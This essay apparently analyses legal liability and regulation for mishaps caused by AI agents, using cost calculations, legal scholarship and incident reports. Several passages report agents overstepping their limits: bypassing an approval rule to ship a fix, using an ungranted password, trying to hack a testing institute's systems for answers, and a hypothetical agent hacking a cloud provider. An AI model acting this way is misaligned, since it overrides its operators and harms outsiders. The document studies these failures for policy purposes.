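Suppose a flaw in a model costs each of 50,000 operators $400 a year, or $20 million in total. The developer could remove the flaw for $5 million. Each operator could instead protect itself with a $1,000 backup system or, for a different kind of flaw, with a narrower credential that costs $20 to set up.

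| Who acts | Total cost | Losses prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $5 million | $20 million | $15 million |
| All operators, at $1,000 each | $50 million | $20 million | −$30 million |
| All operators, at $20 each | $1 million | $20 million | $19 million |

The developer should act if the operators' only option is the backup system, because no operator would sensibly spend $1,000 to save $400. If the $20 credential works, the operators should act instead, because they can prevent the same losses for a fifth of the developer's cost.

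But some operators, like PocketOS, will not narrow their credentials. If 40% of them don't, those 20,000 operators lose $8 million, and the developer's $5 million fix is worth making. The fix breaks even if 12,500 operators, a quarter of the total, fail to narrow their credentials. It also costs $5 million however many people use the model, so with more than 250,000 operators it would be cheaper than giving each of them a $20 credential.

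The developer's fix can also have hidden costs. If it makes the model stop and ask more often, and the interruptions cost each operator more than $300 a year, the $15 million gain disappears. A narrower credential has the hidden benefit of also limiting the damage from hijacking and employees' mistakes.

Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts* that Calabresi wanted to minimise the costs of spreading losses and running the legal system, as well as injuries and the cost of precautions. A developer can spread a loss across all its customers through its prices. To keep legal costs down, Calabresi preferred simple strict-liability rules to arguments about fault. Such rules are hard to arrange for agents because the cheapest cost avoider varies so much. At PocketOS it was arguably Railway, rather than the developer or the operator, because Railway only had to apply its existing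 48-hour delay to deletions by software.

### Permissions and carelessness

One objection is that operators choose the permissions, and a developer cannot know whether a customer has connected its model to a test database or a live one. Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, brought together more than 20 members of the legal community, who disagreed about how much this matters (*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents*, 2026). Some would expect developers only to test for and guard against general risks, since their models have so many uses. Others replied that developers have the most control over how the model behaves.

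One real case from those discussions supports the second group. A company's agent had fixed a bug, but the head of engineering was supposed to approve changes before they went live. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent got around the approval rule and released the fix. A tighter permission might have stopped it, but the company had at least tried to set a limit. The objection, which is strong when an operator sets no limit, is much weaker when the agent gets around one.

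Another worry is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost. If developers had to compensate operators for every deletion, an operator would have little reason to spend even $20 on a narrower credential. To address this, Herbosch proposes reducing the developer's liability in proportion to the operator's carelessness.

A duty to make models safer creates less moral hazard than a duty to pay compensation, because operators still bear whatever losses remain. If better training cut the expected loss from $400 to $100, the $20 credential would still be worthwhile. If training cut the loss to $10, operators would stop using the credential, which would be sensible, at least where no outsider was at risk.

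Some of IMDA's group thought strict liability could make developers careless too, by treating those that invest in testing the same as those that do not. That seems overstated, because a developer whose model fails less often would have fewer claims to pay.

### Why not leave it to contracts?

Dean Ball makes the best case for settling losses by contract in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*. He thinks a developer and its customers should agree on how to divide foreseeable losses, and suggests that AI systems could negotiate the terms for each customer. A florist automating routine work might get millions of dollars in coverage, while a hospital would get less because its uses are riskier. In return, developers would be protected from tort claims. Customers would have a guaranteed payment instead of the uncertain outcome of a lawsuit, and developers that promised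 to cover data deletions would have a reason to prevent them.

Business customers do not have such contracts yet. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) warns that many companies run agents under contracts written for passive software that people control, and that vendors add agent features faster than the contracts change. Renegotiating may not help much. Reed and colleagues expect suppliers to resist promises about how an agent will perform, because the main risk is actions that nobody can predict. IMDA's group also expected companies with more bargaining power to push the risk onto their customers. A large bank might still get good terms, but PocketOS probably could not.

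Strangers are a more serious problem for Ball's proposal. One of his readers objected that an injured stranger has no contract with the developer. Ball suggests that contracts could provide for third parties and that legislators could set minimum terms. But the developer and the operator have little reason to protect strangers voluntarily, and his liability shield would remove the main threat strangers can make, which is to sue. In a comment on Hyperdimensional, the reader also answered the complaint that lawsuits are expensive, pointing out that legal costs usually hurt the victim more than the developer. The reader would rather make lawsuits cheaper than abolish the claims.

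Ball's system would itself impose a duty on developers. He would require them to publish basic information on a model's training, reliability, security and test results, because customers cannot negotiate sensibly over a model they know nothing about.

### Why not leave it to lawsuits?

Weil and his critics disagree about how much lawsuits can achieve. In Lawfare, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung describe tort law as one of several ways to encourage developers to be careful. Weil replied that liability should have a larger role because it makes developers pay for the risks they create. Under current law, though, most victims of ordinary mishaps would recover little or nothing from a developer.

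Courts could extend developers' duty of care to economic losses. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes this for cases where a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. He would also let victims take such cases to a jury without further proof of carelessness. PocketOS might benefit, since its agent used a password it had not been given. Grigorev probably would not, because he had let his agent go ahead.

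Shapira and colleagues mention another possibility, unjust enrichment, under which a court makes a company give up profits it unjustly earned at others' expense. This approach avoids arguments about how much a lost database was worth. But the profit from one customer's $20 subscription is tiny, so the remedy would matter only if a court counted the profits from a whole product.

Ramakrishnan wants regulation as well as liability mainly because liability can discourage developers from looking for problems. Suppose a developer suspects that its model sometimes wipes home folders. A thorough study would help the developer fix the flaw, but would also give victims evidence that the developer knew about it. Reed and colleagues see the same problem among companies that use agents, since a company that monitors its agents very little can plausibly claim ignorance.

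OpenAI disclosed GPT-5.6's destructive tendencies, so fear of lawsuits does not always keep developers from disclosing such problems. However, OpenAI currently has little reason to fear claims over lost business data. If Congress made such claims easier, developers might disclose less unless another law required disclosure.

### Would a rule on developers work?

A rule can require the investigation and disclosure that lawsuits discourage. It can also reduce the competitive disadvantage of spending on safety. Mahmood (2026), in *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, notes that a developer that pays for strong safeguards on its internal agents may have less to spend on improving its models than its rivals do. A common standard would impose that cost on all of them. The same probably applies to the cost of training a model to be more careful with customers' data.

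Mahmood cites the deletions of Lemkin's database and Yue's emails, but he does not conclude from them that the government should regulate how models behave. His mandatory standards for developers are meant to stop attackers from corrupting training data. Such corruption did not cause either deletion. For agents that misbehave without an attacker, he recommends public research funding of tens of millions of dollars a year. Better methods would benefit every developer and user, so no single company has enough reason to pay for them.

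He also points out that developers do not yet know how to guarantee reliable behaviour. That is a good objection to a rule banning destructive actions outright. It is less persuasive against a rule requiring developers to measure such actions and act on the results, since OpenAI substantially reduced destructive actions between two models released a few months apart.

Regulators may struggle to write even that rule well. Reed and colleagues suspect that only staff at the major AI companies have enough expertise to analyse some of the risks. A company can also complete every required document without making its agent less likely to delete something it shouldn't, and Reed and colleagues criticise the EU's AI Act for detailed procedures that invite this kind of box-ticking.

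#### Costs to useful products

Herbosch worries that making developers pay for all the harm their products cause would discourage products whose benefits go partly to people who don't pay for them. Self-driving cars, for instance, can make roads safer for everyone, but their makers cannot charge everyone who benefits. He suggests that insurance schemes or public subsidies could cover some of the harm. His worry applies less to coding agents, which are involved in most documented mishaps, because the businesses that use them get most of the benefit and pay for it.

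In the earlier example, the developer could pass on the whole cost of its fix by charging each operator an extra $100. The average operator would still be $300 better off. But one that already had narrow credentials and good backups would pay $100 for almost nothing, so careful operators would subsidise careless ones. On the other hand, Mahmood reports that security concerns are slowing the use of agents, particularly in the US government. Good standards might therefore increase the use of agents.

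#### Small models

A small model can delete a database as easily as a large one. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the false police tip, and most of the agents in the *Agents of Chaos* experiment ran on a downloadable model. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, criticises laws that use technical features, such as the computing power used in training, to decide whom to oversee. He would instead look at how carefully people build AI systems.

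Defenders of such thresholds have a good argument when the risks are catastrophic. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that general-purpose models can be dangerous because of what they can do, regardless of their intended use. The argument is much weaker for mishaps such as deleting the wrong folder, because a model's ability to design a weapon has little to do with whether it checks what it is deleting.

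For mishaps, the number of operators is a better guide. The $5 million fix is worthwhile if it saves at least 12,500 operators $400 each. A developer with 2,000 customers could save them only $800,000, however powerful its model. A rule could therefore apply to any developer whose models run agents for many customers, and cover all the models it sells for that purpose. Three companies supply the models for nearly all widely used agents, so this rule would cover mostly the same companies as a frontier-developer rule. It would also include their small models, but would still miss a small model from a developer with few customers.

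### Do small mishaps warn of large ones?

Some people care about mishaps mainly as signs of worse to come. If agents disobey orders and delete databases now, more capable ones might disobey and do damage that nobody can reverse. Tech Policy Press uses recent incidents to argue that advanced AI is an ultrahazardous activity. In one, a model that the UK AI Security Institute was testing tried to break into the institute's systems to find the answers to an impossible task. In another, state-sponsored hackers used Claude, which is misuse and therefore poor evidence that models disobey the people in charge of them.

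The same behavior, getting around a limit to finish a task, can cause both an everyday error and a catastrophic loss of control. PocketOS's agent did this with the token, and OpenAI's agents did it on a larger scale at Medicare and Hugging Face. Reed and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, may teach agents to evade monitoring and safeguards that hinder them.

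IMDA's group imagined how such behaviour could turn an errand into an attack. Alice asks her agent to book a popular class that opens at midnight. The document with her details is offline, so the agent hacks the cloud provider that stores it. She has told it to ask before doing anything serious, but she is asleep and the class may fill up. The hack exposes other customers' data, which criminals use for identity theft. The agent in the real bug-fix case also acted because the person who could approve its action was unavailable, and the two cases differ mainly in the agent's skill and what it can reach.

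Other mishaps came from simple mistakes, which are not what would cause a loss of control. Gupta's agent acted as if it had created a folder when it had not, and Grigorev's used the wrong list. Neither was trying to evade anyone's limits. Greater capability should make such mistakes rarer, but it makes a model that evades limits more dangerous.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the type of mishap matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a general tendency to evade limits, and that models with this tendency get around an "access denied" error in 60% of tests, compared with 20% for models without it. If the model gets around the error in one test, the probability that it has the tendency rises to 25%, which is (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2). But if both kinds of model confuse two folders equally often, a folder mistake leaves the probability at 10%. Even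 a thousand such mistakes would not be a good reason to expect a catastrophe, although they would be a good reason to improve the model.

A model that evades controls could cause a catastrophe only if it also had dangerous skills and access, and people failed to stop it. Reducing small accidents does not necessarily reduce large ones. Before an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the company had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that the refinery was safe. Similarly, a developer could eliminate most accidental deletions while its models remained prone to evading controls.

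Ordinary errors can also do great harm without any loss of control, if many agents make them at the same time. Reed and colleagues give the example of financial firms whose agents adopt similar strategies because they run on similar models. The agents could all sell the same asset at once and make the market fall suddenly, even though each had obeyed its instructions. A British parliamentary committee has recommended AI-specific stress tests for the financial system.

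Lawsuits are also inadequate for both mishaps and catastrophes. A victim of a mishap often loses too little to be worth suing over, while the damage from a catastrophe could exceed everything the developer owns, so the threat of having to pay for it deters the developer much less. An article in Lawfare proposes that frontier companies should jointly cover catastrophic damages that one of them could not pay, which would give them a reason to watch each other. Because the proposal covers only catastrophic damages, it would not help someone who lost $400 in a mishap.

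### Which remedy suits which failure?

No single company can prevent every kind of mishap, so the duties should differ too. The table shows one way to divide them.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Who should have the main duty |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | The same flaw affects many operators, who do not know about each other | Developer |
| Published tests of destructive actions | Customers cannot compare models | Developer |
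| Safe defaults | Operators leave risky settings unchanged | Application maker |
| Activity logs | Nobody can establish what happened | Application maker builds them, operator keeps them |
| Shared liability | An outsider cannot work out whom to sue | Developer, application maker and operator |
| Compulsory insurance | An operator cannot pay an outsider it has harmed | Operator |
| Deployment standards | The agent has more access than its job requires | Operator |

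**Incident reporting.** Developers should report recurring failures rather than every minor mishap, such as a deleted folder. A rule might require a report once the same failure has affected 20 customers in a month. Application makers would have to pass on their customers' complaints to developers.

Customers could compare published test results only if all developers ran the same tests. IMDA suggests that developers disclose gaps in how well a model follows instructions and how often it asks a person to confirm an action. Application makers should repeat the tests on their finished products, because the instructions and tools they add can change the results.

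By default, an agent could be unable to delete backups or spend more than a small sum, and the operator could then loosen those limits. This leaves operators in control of permissions but protects those who never look at the settings. Cloud providers should have a similar duty to delay permanent deletions. A developer that sells its own agent would have the application maker's duties as well.

Mahmood wants activity logs to record every action an agent takes, including which tools it used and which files it changed. The logs need to be compulsory, at least for businesses whose agents can harm outsiders, because careless operators would otherwise have a reason not to keep them.

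**Shared liability.** IMDA's group discussed letting a victim claim from any of several companies, which would then divide the cost according to how much control each had. One company could pay the victim before they all agreed on their shares. To keep the cost predictable, legislators could cap liability or limit claims to people closely affected by the agent's action. Herbosch would expect operators to take more care as developers told them more about an agent's limitations. Developers could then reduce their share of liability by publishing what they know, which would partly offset the incentive for secrecy that worries Ramakrishnan.

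Compulsory car insurance is a reasonable model for insuring AI agents, since its main purpose is to protect people outside the car. A business whose agents can cancel strangers' bookings might have to buy insurance, but someone who uses an agent to sort holiday photographs should not have to. Developers would be better candidates for the joint scheme for catastrophic damages.

Mahmood would adapt deployment standards to the setting, because a military system needs stricter controls than one in an ordinary office. Basic standards could require giving an agent only the access it needs and running risky code in a sandbox. Such standards would also cover agents that run on small or downloadable models.

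Rules for operators can also influence suppliers. Reed and colleagues describe how Britain's Financial Conduct Authority requires financial firms to have the companies that run their IT promise access to data and cooperation with the regulator, among other things. Those companies responded by offering contracts designed for financial firms. A similar rule for agents could help a small bank obtain test results and logs that it would struggle to negotiate for alone.
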